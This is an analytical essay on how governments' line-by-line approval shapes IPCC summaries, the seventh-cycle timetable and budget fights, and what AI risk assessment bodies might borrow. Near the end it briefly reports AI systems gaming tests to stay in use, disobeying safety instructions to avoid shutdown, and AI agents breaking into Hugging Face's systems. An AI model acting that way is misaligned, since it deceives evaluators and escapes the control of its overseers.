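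The authors' main strength is their right to rule on the science. If the plenary changed a statement without their consent, the IPCC would face severe criticism. But they are under pressure to compromise, and losing their temper does not help. When Santer protested in 1995 that the Saudis had skipped the contact group, Al Sabban replied that an author's job was to serve governments, "not to have an independent opinion". Threatening to resign can work better. In 2014 delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome, one of its authors, recalls that the delegates became more cooperative once the authors threatened to leave, and the two sides agreed the next day.

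### Recording a disagreement

Since 1991, the IPCC's rules have let governments record a differing view, so in principle no single country can force a sentence out. A government that disagrees with a sentence can say so in a footnote to the summary. But De Pryck finds that governments dislike being named in footnotes and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead, which far fewer people read. Footnotes seem to work best as a threat, as in 1995, when Saudi Arabia gave way to avoid one.

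The United States used the rule in March 2023, when governments were adopting the long text of the sixth assessment's synthesis report. China and Mexico wanted to keep a figure showing how much more investment in cutting emissions each region needed. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted to remove it because governments had not approved it in the mitigation report. Governments adopted the page with the figure in it and the United States had its opposition noted, which is how the rule is supposed to work.

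Governments go through the longer text a page at a time, but they approve the summary line by line. A delegation that wants a sentence removed from the summary has little reason to accept a note instead, because it knows that the chair needs a finished document within days. The other delegations may give up the sentence to avoid another night of negotiation. In 2014, the economist Robert Stavins saw sentences removed because one or two countries objected to them.

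### Counting the changes

Most accounts of these sessions are anecdotes from people who took part. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) instead compares the drafts that governments received for written comment with the approved versions, for all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments.

All eight summaries grew, by between 17% and 53%. The average length rose from about 5,600 words to 7,300 in the fourth assessment and from about 8,300 to 10,500 in the fifth. Four summaries gained figures and two lost some. In six of the eight, authors and delegates removed only 7 to 17 words for every 100 they added. The exceptions were the 2007 impacts summary, where they removed 47, and the 2014 mitigation summary, where they removed 33. Both came from unusually tense sessions. Mach and colleagues cannot tell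 whether the tension caused the cuts or whether the summary authors had rewritten so much beforehand that delegates arrived annoyed.

They then examined every change to one summary, that of Working Group II in 2014. They counted 886 revisions. The authors had made 598 of these before the plenary, in response to governments' written comments, and the remaining 288 came during it. The plenary revisions were wordier, making up a third of the total but almost half of the growth in length. Mach and colleagues also assigned each revision two purposes. The main ones differed between the two stages:

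| Purpose | Share before the plenary | Share in the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| More complete examples | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |

Politically sensitive passages often grew more than the rest. In 2013 the text on the apparent slowdown in warming grew from 54 words to 128, and in 2014 the findings on global economic damage grew from 113 to 259. Delegates who cannot agree on which of two facts to stress can often agree to include both, as they did with climate sensitivity in Stockholm.

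Governments shortened or deleted a few passages. In the 2014 mitigation summary, they cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233 and removed three figures showing emissions by region or income group. They also deleted a box on what counts as dangerous climate change from the 2014 synthesis report. A similar box had survived the Working Group II session that spring and grown by a third, so the subject alone did not decide the outcome. Mach and colleagues, including Chris Field, who co-chaired that session, think good chairing had much to do with it.

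Three of the study's four authors had helped run the assessment whose summary they studied. They knew why each change had been made, which no outsider would, but they also had reason to see the changes as improvements. Mach coded the changes, and Freeman, the only author who had not edited the report, checked the coding. The approval session was also calmer than the one on mitigation, so the results may not apply to the most contentious sessions.

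More fundamentally, word counts do not measure distortion. Deleting "very" from "very likely" shortens a summary by one word but lowers the minimum probability from 90% to 66%, while a hundred added words may clarify a finding or obscure it. Classifying changes by purpose does not solve this problem, because a coder can label a change "emphasis" without deciding whether the new emphasis is fairer. The study makes it hard to believe that governments spend most of their time cutting text, but it cannot show whether the approved sentences are as accurate as the ones they replaced.

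### How the carbon budget survived

In 2013 governments approved the finding that warming rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, though many of them disliked it. The relationship is almost linear because each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Any temperature limit therefore implies a fixed total of emissions, the carbon budget, and emissions must fall to about zero once the world has used it up.

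The finding raised awkward questions about who could use the rest of the budget and how much coal, oil and gas would have to stay in the ground. In *Changing climate change*, Lahn (2020) traced how the finding got into the report, using IPCC documents and interviews with scientists. Governments do not seem to have asked for it when they planned the assessment. Some of the scientists writing the chapter on long-term climate change had helped to develop the idea, and the chapter team wanted something new to report. Researchers who presented the idea to climate negotiators in 2009 had learned that it would have to go through the IPCC before policymakers could really consider it.

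The carbon budget was the last part of the physical science summary that governments approved in Stockholm. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among those that opposed it. One complaint was that the main figure left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

The authors had expected trouble because of review comments and rumours. They had backed each sentence in the chapter with plenty of references, so that nobody could claim it rested on one team's work. During the session, they kept in touch with colleagues elsewhere who could compile model results whenever a delegate asked for more information. The argument lasted into the early hours of the last day. With a press conference approaching, the objectors gave in and accepted the section with some additions. According to Mach and colleagues, the passage grew from 145 words to 275.

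The authors' preparation probably helped, since objectors could not easily argue that the finding lacked support. But Lahn's evidence comes largely from scientists involved in the process, who may give themselves more credit than the delegates would. The finding also rested on a physical relationship that several teams had found independently. The approaching deadline hurt the objectors more than the authors, though the reverse is usual when delegates use time pressure to get text deleted.

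A year later, the synthesis report included a table that compared the remaining budgets with the carbon in known fossil fuels. It passed without controversy, which surprised scientists, some of whom guessed that governments such as Saudi Arabia's had not been paying attention. But some developing countries wanted the table to include budgets for 1.5°C of warming, which researchers had barely studied. The authors feared these countries would otherwise oppose the table, so they produced the numbers from models designed for higher temperature targets. Government pressure therefore added numbers with a weak basis in the literature, a risk that people who worry about deletions tend to overlook.

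### The deletions of 2014

The Working Group III session in Berlin in April 2014 went much worse for the authors. The climate treaties of the 1990s had divided the world into developed countries, which accepted emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol, and developing countries, which did not. By 2014 some developing countries had become large emitters, and governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The authors' draft sorted countries into four income groups, which a negotiator could use to argue that richer developing countries should do more.

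Hughes found the same dispute in governments' written comments on the draft. One government asked the authors to delete a phrase saying that the Kyoto Protocol did not directly regulate developing countries' fast-growing emissions. Another called it "biased and factually incorrect" to say that developed countries bore much of the responsibility, because developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions since 1850.

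A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. People close to the talks told the Center for American Progress that Saudi Arabia objected to the income groups, with support from India, Qatar, Egypt, Venezuela and several others. The opponents worried that negotiators would use the summary in the talks on the new agreement. Delegates deleted the figures (Hughes counts four, Mach and colleagues three), the related text and any mention of where to find the material in the full report. Some of the authors later published the figures in *Science*.

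The section on international cooperation had less time. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins, 2014) reproduces a letter to the co-chairs that Stavins, who had led the work on that section with Zou Ji, sent after the session. The plenary reached the section at about 10 p.m. on the last scheduled evening and soon handed it to a contact group, which had two hours. The group removed nearly every explanation and example under the headings, and the plenary approved the rest at about 3 a.m. Stavins puts the cut at almost 75%. Mach and colleagues put it at 66%, perhaps because they measured from an earlier draft.

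Nearly all the delegates in the group, from rich and poor countries alike, rejected text that might weaken their position in the climate talks, and Stavins did not blame any particular country. Many of them were negotiators in those talks, so the IPCC was asking them to approve an assessment of agreements they had negotiated themselves. Stavins called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest and concluded that governments should not approve text on this subject at all.

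Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist who co-chaired the working group and had been responsible for the session, was less worried. Some authors had joked that the document was now a summary *by* policymakers, a description Edenhofer rejects in the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). He regretted the loss of material on past climate policies but argued, in an article quoted by Carbon Brief, that the authors' involvement had kept the summary consistent with the report. That does not quite answer Stavins, since a consistent summary can still leave out material governments dislike. Edenhofer thought the deeper difficulty was that facts and values are entangled in any assessment of policy. He wanted scientists to map the possible routes and leave governments to choose one.

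David Victor, an American political scientist who had worked on the country groupings, thought the problem could not be fully fixed. He told National Geographic (2014) that bodies that need consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics". He expected small improvements at best and suggested looking to national assessments for controversial subjects.

Navroz Dubash of the Centre for Policy Research in New Delhi disagreed. He and two of his co-authors on the report, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha of the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), argued that government approval sets the IPCC's reports apart from many other technical reports. SEI's *Political implications of data presentation* summarises their view that shielding the summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more and to start earlier.

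The two deletions had different causes. Countries can be grouped accurately by income, treaty category or historical emissions, but each grouping makes a different government look responsible. The objectors were right that the choice had political consequences, and earlier talks might have produced a summary with two or three groupings side by side. Earlier talks would have helped Stavins's section less, because it assessed how well past agreements had worked, and the parties to those agreements would have had the same interest in a flattering assessment a year earlier.

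### Interlaken, March 2023

Governments met in the Swiss town of Interlaken in March 2023 to approve the synthesis of the sixth assessment. They had already approved much of the wording in earlier reports, but *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN environmental meetings, still describes a difficult negotiation. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia asked to remove a mention of carbon dioxide and methane from a sentence on how greenhouse gases had warmed the planet. After a huddle, delegates moved the two gases to a new footnote, which gave the contribution of each gas but which fewer people would see.

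The authors refused some requests. When Iran proposed adding natural causes of warming, an author replied that their effect was minimal. India, supported by several other countries, wanted the summary to give the whole history of emissions instead of only the growth since 1990. The authors confirmed that figures for both periods were accurate, and the summary included both.

*Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023) describes the session from the viewpoint of developing countries. Bose and Bomzan write that developed countries accused others of delaying the work but delayed it themselves when the text concerned money. According to one sentence in the text, the 10% of households with the highest emissions per person cause 34–45% of household emissions. India wanted to add that about two-thirds of these households live in developed countries. The United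 States opposed the addition, and the sentence stayed unchanged.

This result shows that the consensus rule makes it much easier for a single country to make a summary less informative than more informative, unless the authors already have the extra fact and are willing to use it. When a government blocks an addition, the authors' original sentence remains, but when it blocks the sentence itself, there may be nothing left.

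The session ended 49 hours late, and by then most delegates from developing countries had left because they could not change their travel plans. The secretariat offered to arrange longer stays, but almost none could remain. According to Bose and Bomzan, the few developing countries still there for the formal adoption included China, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Cuba. Those who remained agreed informally to avoid further changes unless essential, out of fairness to those who had left.

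By then everyone was exhausted. China asked why the authors had changed "countries" to "regions" in a sentence on finance, and they changed it back after one of them answered that they were "as depleted as delegates" and could not remember.

The departures weakened the claim that all governments had agreed, because delegates who had left could not object. India warned against "sacrificing inclusivity in the pursuit of accuracy", although exhaustion among delegates harms accuracy too. Brazil and Mexico proposed longer sessions or money for a second delegate from each developing country. Scheduling more days seems sensible, since the IPCC's secretary said that approval sessions always overrun, but it would also ease the deadline pressure that makes objectors settle, as happened over the carbon budget. Paying for second delegates would help small delegations without giving anyone more time to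 stall.

### Do governments soften the findings or exaggerate them?

John Houghton, who co-chaired Working Group I for many years, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. That claim is very hard to defend after the Berlin session. It is less clear in which direction governments' changes shift the summaries.

Stavins and many climate campaigners think governments remove whatever they find uncomfortable, while other critics suspect governments of favoring alarming text. Tol (2014) told Congress that people volunteer for the IPCC because they worry about climate change, and that environment agencies often nominate them. *Stavins and Tol on IPCC WG3* (Curry, 2014) quotes Tol's proposal to take the panel away from the "climate bureaucracy" and give it to academic authorities. If environment ministries gain money and influence from alarm, they have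 a reason to choose worried authors and approve worrying sentences.

Tol's argument is mostly about who writes the report. He withdrew from drafting the impacts summary before delegates had gone through it, so his objection to its alarming tone is not evidence of how they changed it. Authors' habits of caution would also work against the selection he describes. But some governments do push for stronger language. Caribbean states often intervened during the sixth assessment to support the authors and stress the urgency of cutting emissions. In Interlaken, Ukraine asked for a reference to "intensifying warming" to underline the need for emergency measures. Governments other than the Gulf oil exporters also sought weaker language. Quartz reported that Norway had watered down language on cutting emissions.

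Some governments push for milder wording and others for more alarming wording, and each can block a statement, so the summary will most likely lose sharp statements of every kind. It need not be milder or more alarming than the chapters on average. The effect probably also depends on the subject. In the cases here, physical findings mostly survived with added detail, while judgements about countries and their agreements did not. Nobody seems to have measured the overall effect. Researchers could measure it by giving specialists unlabelled sentences from the draft and the approved version and asking how well each one matches the chapter.

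The best argument for approval is still that it gives governments shared ownership of the summary, which makes it awkward for them to dispute a finding later, although some have. Stavins stressed that the governments in Berlin had not changed the 15 chapters or the technical summary, a longer document that they comment on but do not approve. This protects researchers and others who know where to look, but it is less help to a minister's adviser who has only an hour to read, especially if delegates have also deleted the reference to the relevant chapter.

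Stavins wanted the IPCC to send the public to the technical summary instead of the approved one. Readers would then get the authors' account, but a government could dismiss it because it had never agreed to it. The panel could keep the approved summary and, on the same day, publish a list of everything delegates had removed from the authors' draft. In 2014 readers had to wait until July, when the authors published such a list themselves in *Science*.

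## Keeping a timetable when governments can block it

The consensus rule also applies to each report's outline, its publication date and the budget that pays for it. A government that expects to lose an argument over a finding can try to keep the subject out of the outline, or to delay the report until after the decision it was meant to inform.

Delegates bargained over the outlines of the seventh assessment in Hangzhou in February 2025, as Keating, McSweeney and Tandon (2025) describe in *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. Saudi Arabia and India objected to a chapter title that singled out "tipping points", and delegates moved the phrase into a subordinate clause of a longer title. About 20 countries supported adding plain-language overviews to the chapters, but the panel dropped the idea after Algeria, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia opposed it.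 Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said the talks had "some of the quality of an approval session", although work on writing the reports had not yet begun.

### How long a cycle takes

The IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The first took about two years, and the gap between assessments has since grown from five years to nine. The pandemic and three special reports helped lengthen the last gap. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments agreed the following January to publish its synthesis report in 2029. They have not agreed when the three working group volumes should appear.

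The dispute is about the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement that is meant to guide countries' next emission targets. The second stocktake ends in late 2028 at the COP33 climate summit. The IPCC's cycle of six or seven years cannot stay aligned with a five-year review. The IPCC has known this since at least 2017, when it considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping seven years and writing special reports for the stocktakes. The group that studied these options could not agree on one, according to Bomzan (2026), *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for Third World Network, a group of non-governmental organisations that favours the later schedule.

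### Six meetings without a date

Governments failed to agree on dates in Istanbul in January 2024 and again in Sofia that summer. In Hangzhou the IPCC's scientific leaders proposed a schedule that would deliver all three volumes in time for the stocktake. Italy and Ireland suggested adding a month. Several countries, including India and South Africa, replied that a month or two made no real difference, and proposed July 2028 for physical science, December 2028 for impacts and April 2029 for mitigation. An Indian delegate called this a "considerable display of flexibility", but some developed countries rejected the proposal. The meeting ran more than 30 hours late, and Jamaica had to speak for other small island states whose delegates had gone home.

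To avoid losing more time, Skea persuaded governments to start recruiting authors without a timetable. A co-chair of Working Group II pointed out that scientists were being asked to volunteer without knowing for how long. In Lima in October 2025, governments rejected a compromise with longer timelines, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025).

The fifth meeting, in Bangkok in March 2026, got stuck on whether to discuss the dates. Skea had left them off the provisional agenda because he saw no sign that governments would change their positions. Saudi Arabia, India and others insisted on adding them. Some small delegations had stayed at home because the dates were not on the agenda, and others had no instructions to negotiate them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records that India, Saudi Arabia, China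 and Brazil then supported setting up a task group to work on the dates before the next session. Panama, Chile, Norway, France and several others refused, so both sides blocked something. Delegates also could not approve the minutes of their previous three meetings, because they disagreed about whether minutes should identify which countries had made which statements.

The sixth meeting opened in Addis Ababa on 12 October 2026. A contact group produced seven possible schedules and cut them to four, which Bomzan lists:

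| Option | Physical science (I) | Impacts (II) | Mitigation (III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening when time ran out. He later said the overrun had again forced delegates from vulnerable countries to leave, as Ligaiula (2026) reports in *Chair Skea warns against excluding vulnerable nations from IPCC decisions*.

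After three years of argument, all four remaining options would publish the physical science volume by May 2028, so the dispute is now only about the volumes on impacts and mitigation. The early schedules have lost some of their value, because under every option these two volumes would miss the technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts review the evidence and which ends in June 2028. They could still inform the political talks at the end of the year. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three volumes by April 2028, in time for the technical phase, but that schedule was not among the final four.

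### The reasons on each side

Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028. They argue that governments should use the latest science to set their next targets, and that a report that arrives after the stocktake will have much less influence. The Netherlands made this point in Bangkok, while the Cook Islands and others said the co-chairs' schedule left enough time for review. Hungary added that later deadlines do not make a process more inclusive.

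India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of a later schedule. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, also lists China as a supporter. India wants scientists in developing countries to have time to publish research that IPCC authors can assess. It also argues that hurrying now would not solve the underlying problem, because no volume of the next assessment could be ready for the 2033 stocktake anyway. Kenya opposes back-to-back reviews and wants authors to have time to absorb comments. Saudi Arabia objects to crowding the approval sessions together and says a select group's political priorities should not set the schedule.

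The early schedule, option 1, is somewhat tighter than the one for the sixth assessment. The IPCC named that assessment's authors in April 2018 and planned to publish the first volume 36 months later and the last after 42. The pandemic delayed them to 40 and 48 months. The IPCC appointed the current authors in August 2025, so under option 1 the first volume would take 33 months and the last 37.

Many governments send a single delegate or cannot review the drafts, so the argument about capacity is a serious one. But the least developed countries and small islands, which have the fewest officials to spare, mostly want the reports sooner. A ministry with nobody to read a draft would also gain little from extra months, because it needs money for reviewers more than time.

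It is harder to say how much of the resistance is about capacity. A government that sells oil has an obvious interest in keeping a mitigation report out of the talks on new targets. After the Hangzhou meeting, Skea, who had heard the delegates in private, said the opposition concerned the burden of reviewing drafts and not the link with the stocktake. One way to test this would be to offer the early schedule with well-spaced reviews and paid reviewers, which governments worried mainly about capacity should find much easier to accept. Somebody could also estimate how many more papers from developing countries a later cut-off date would let in, since both sides currently rely on assumptions about the number.

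The rule favours delay, whatever the motives. In April 2026 Skea told Keating that publishing all three volumes by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Governments have now put the decision off until March 2027. Those who wanted a later schedule did not have to persuade anyone, because each meeting that ended without agreement made a later schedule more likely.

The written rules may offer a solution, because the WMO regulations that apply to unresolved matters of procedure provide for votes. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia asked the panel to require consensus for procedural decisions too, which suggests it thinks the present rule may leave room for a vote. The Netherlands opposed the change. A vote could settle the dates if governments accepted that the timetable was a matter of procedure. But the losing side would still have to approve the summaries line by line, and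 could retaliate at that stage.

### The budget

In 2024 and 2025, the IPCC spent more from its trust fund than it received in voluntary contributions from governments and other donors. In March 2026 its secretariat forecast that the cash would run out by the end of 2028. South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150%, but the secretariat called for a substantial increase in contributions overall.

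The second problem is that the secretariat may not spend even the money it has unless governments approve a budget, and the budget depends on how many meetings and reviews each year will contain. Some countries objected to budget proposals because they seemed to assume a particular timetable. Saudi Arabia had warned of this in Bangkok. In Addis Ababa, governments agreed on neither a timetable nor a budget, and the IPCC faced the new year without authority to pay for author meetings. Scientists working on the reports protested in an open letter, according to Berwyn's *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (2026).

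Governments resumed the session online in early December. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part, and a negotiator from Chad told Keating that fewer than ten managed to. Much of the argument for a later timetable was that developing countries needed time to participate, but most of Africa was absent when governments made the decision that kept the panel running.

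Early on 4 December, delegates agreed a partial budget for 2027 and deferred the dates to the next in-person session, in Singapore in March, where they already have to approve a special report on cities. The IPCC announced in a press release that it could continue work on everything planned for the cycle, and quoted Skea praising the "constructive tone" of the talks. According to Carbon Brief, Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told *Le Figaro* that the release was "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions". Skea himself called the deal a "severe compromise". Vautard's account seems more accurate, since a partial budget for one year keeps the IPCC open but does not resolve the dispute that caused the crisis.

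### The absence of the United States

The IPCC is also managing without its largest donor. The United States has supplied about 30% of all voluntary contributions since 1988. Its total of more than 53 million Swiss francs is over four times that of the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union. In February 2025 the Trump administration barred officials from travelling to the IPCC session in Hangzhou, the first the country had missed. NASA also ended the contract for the staff who supported Working Group III. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention.

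The US withdrawal will make the shortage of money worse, but the trust fund was already in deficit in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Other countries made up the difference when Trump cut American contributions in 2017. They may find this harder now that many are cutting spending on international bodies.

American scientists have kept more of their role in the IPCC than their government has. The American Geophysical Union (a scientific society) and a group of universities nominated candidates when the government did not. Kate Calvin, who was NASA's chief scientist, was still co-chairing Working Group III in March 2026. But authors need travel money and time off work, and scientists at federal agencies can no longer count on either.

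Skea said the American absence from Hangzhou "didn't disturb the basic way that the meeting operated", since about 60 members miss every session anyway. The panel may even find it easier to approve its summaries without the United States, because under the consensus rule a large government that rejects the whole subject could do more damage by attending than by staying away. But if a later president brings the United States back, other countries will find it harder to hold it to a summary it did not approve.

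### Faster assessments

Some climate assessments appear every year because no government has to approve them. The closest to the IPCC's own work is Indicators of Global Climate Change, which Piers Forster of the University of Leeds and several dozen colleagues, many of them IPCC authors, started in 2023. They apply the methods Working Group I used in the sixth assessment to the latest data on emissions, human-caused warming and the remaining carbon budget. The results appear in a journal about six months after the year they describe.

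This can make a large difference. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The 2025 edition of the indicators put the remaining budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of that year. Emissions of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year explain about 200 billion of the fall, and revised data and methods explain most of the rest. An official who took the approved figure and subtracted five years of emissions would have arrived at more than twice the updated budget. An error that large after five years would be even more worrying in a field that moves as fast as AI.

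Two UN bodies also publish yearly reports without line-by-line government approval. The WMO describes the state of the climate, and UNEP compares countries' pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. The research group World Weather Attribution is faster still, estimating within days or weeks how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave or flood, usually before peer review.

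These products are fast partly because they cover narrow questions. Forster's team can update a number when the method for calculating it already exists, but a yearly update is poorly suited to settling how quickly an ice sheet might collapse or which adaptation policies work. The team also gets some of its authority from following the IPCC's methods, and that authority will weaken as the sixth assessment ages.

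They also give up the governments' endorsement, which makes it easier for a negotiator to dismiss a figure such as the 130 billion tonnes. Saudi Arabia made a similar objection in Bangkok, when Working Group I's progress report came with an attached account of a scientific workshop on tipping points. Saudi delegates wanted the account deleted and said attaching it would require line-by-line approval. The IPCC's legal officer replied that a progress report does not imply the panel's endorsement. Saudi Arabia still refused to take note of the report, and the meeting moved on without doing so.

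The stocktake can draw on other sources, including reports by UN agencies, so it would still have evidence if IPCC volumes were late. For most physical quantities, the yearly reports may serve negotiators better than an approved summary that is several years old. They are a weaker substitute on mitigation, where governments dispute who should act and have more reason to reject a text they did not approve.

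## Which features could carry over to AI risk assessment

The two international bodies that now assess AI have more in common with the yearly climate reports than with the IPCC. Experts write their reports, and governments don't have to approve the text. But several people who proposed such a body wanted governments more closely involved. One of the two bodies is still working out its procedures, so it could adopt features of the IPCC.

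### The two AI bodies

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. A secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute supports the work, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

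More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to an advisory panel. According to a note in the report, these advisers were limited to "technical feedback only".

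Under the rules summarised on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, contributors should work towards consensus and explain where experts disagree. If differences remain, the report can note dissenting views. Ireland's adviser did this in the interim report of May 2024, recording a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". The UK government says the advisers also agree to promote the findings in their own countries, which may create a little of the sense of ownership that governments get from approving IPCC reports.

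The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommended 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, as New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts to Guide Governance* reports. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Bengio chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chair.

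The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) describes the report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. According to a UN press release, its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The UN Panel has not published a rule for settling disagreements. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, traces this to the Panel's founding resolution. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they left the rules of procedure to the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. The IPCC's member governments decide such rules themselves.

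| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | Member governments, one report at a time | UK government, after a summit | UN General Assembly, with a standing mandate |
| Choice of authors | Governments and observers nominate, the Bureau chooses | UK government chose the chair, who leads the experts | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints |
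| Governments' role in the text | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | Advisers give technical feedback | None |
| Companies | Staff can be authors, reviewers or observers | Some senior advisers came from industry in 2024 | Four of 40 members work mainly for big US technology firms |
| Disagreement | No votes, and governments rarely record dissent | Experts seek consensus, and dissent can be noted | "Broad consensus", with no published rule |
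| Final say | Governments on the summary, authors on the chapters | Chair and experts | Panel members |
| Time between reports | Five to nine years | About one year | One year, with briefs in between |

The two AI bodies are not independent. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN Panel contributed to the 2025 edition of the safety report, and the Panel's preliminary report cites the 2026 edition. Agreement between their conclusions is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

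### How AI differs from climate as a subject

Climate scientists can usually check each other's data, which is how a rival group found the errors in Christy's satellite record. University climatologists could also work out most of what Exxon's scientists knew about warming. But much of the best evidence about an AI system belongs to the company that built it, and outsiders cannot reconstruct that company's internal tests.

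In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) list some of the information companies hold, including test results, how widely customers use a system, and effects the company has observed. Companies keep much of this secret for commercial reasons, and legal worries or competition can influence what they share. In 2024, the safety report had no way to use company-held or classified data. A panel restricted to published sources could misjudge a company's safeguards, however carefully it read those sources, because the company can leave its failures out of what it publishes.

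Even if assessors saw the company's tests, they could not fully rely on the results. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and can produce misleading results that make them more likely to stay in use.

AI also changes much faster than the climate. The UN Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continues, the growth over any period is:

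growth = 2^(months elapsed / doubling time in months)

On the tightest schedule that governments have discussed for the IPCC's seventh assessment, the first volume would take 33 months to write. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 26-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 300-fold if it doubled every four. In one year, it would grow between three and eight times. Task length is only one measure of what AI can do, and the trend may not last, but even a yearly report could be badly out of date before the next one appears.

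The UN Panel has already had to catch up with an event of this kind. Its July report described AI systems disobeying safety instructions in laboratories to avoid shutdown. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio stressed that the conditions for losing control had now come together outside a laboratory.

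The literature on AI is very large, but peer reviewers have checked less of what an assessment needs. NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Yet *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) points out that basic facts, such as what people use the main models for, remain poorly documented. Researchers often skip peer review because it is slow. The safety report therefore accepts unreviewed work that its writers judge to be original, influential and open about its methods and limitations.

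AI risk assessors depend on the companies they are assessing. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the UN Panel for this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The Panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, but its own claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The Panel probably has little choice for now, but it could at least mark which findings depend on a company's own tests.

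The disasters that people disagree about most have never happened. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but nobody can do this for a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop on AI risk modelling with 22 experts, point out that a model cannot be shown to be valid until someone tests it against outcomes, but its purpose is to prevent those outcomes. Even ordinary comparisons are getting harder. To estimate how much AI helps hackers, researchers need to know what hackers achieve without it, but soon few hackers may work without it.

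Parts of a risk model can still be tested. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices access to an AI system and compare their performance on a task with that of novices without access. They can check the result against the risk model's estimate for that step. If the estimate is wrong, they can correct it, though a correct estimate for one step doesn't prove that the whole model is right.

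### Government commissioning

Pouget and colleagues proposed two processes for assessing AI because they concluded that no single one could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. Their paper followed a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The UN would run an assessment like the IPCC's over several years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments deeply involved. Independent scientists would write a separate yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions it addressed.

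The UN instead chose a yearly, scientist-led assessment that covers nearly everything. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a process might dilute the content on risk and still fail to win governments' support. So far the first concern looks misplaced, since Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report gives too much prominence to catastrophic risk and the most advanced systems. It is too early to judge whether the process will win governments' support.

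Governments disagreed about their role in the UN Panel, much as Bolin would have expected. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a limited channel for guiding the Panel's administration and more say in nominations, while developed countries opposed any channel for government influence. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States had insisted on an intergovernmental body for climate.

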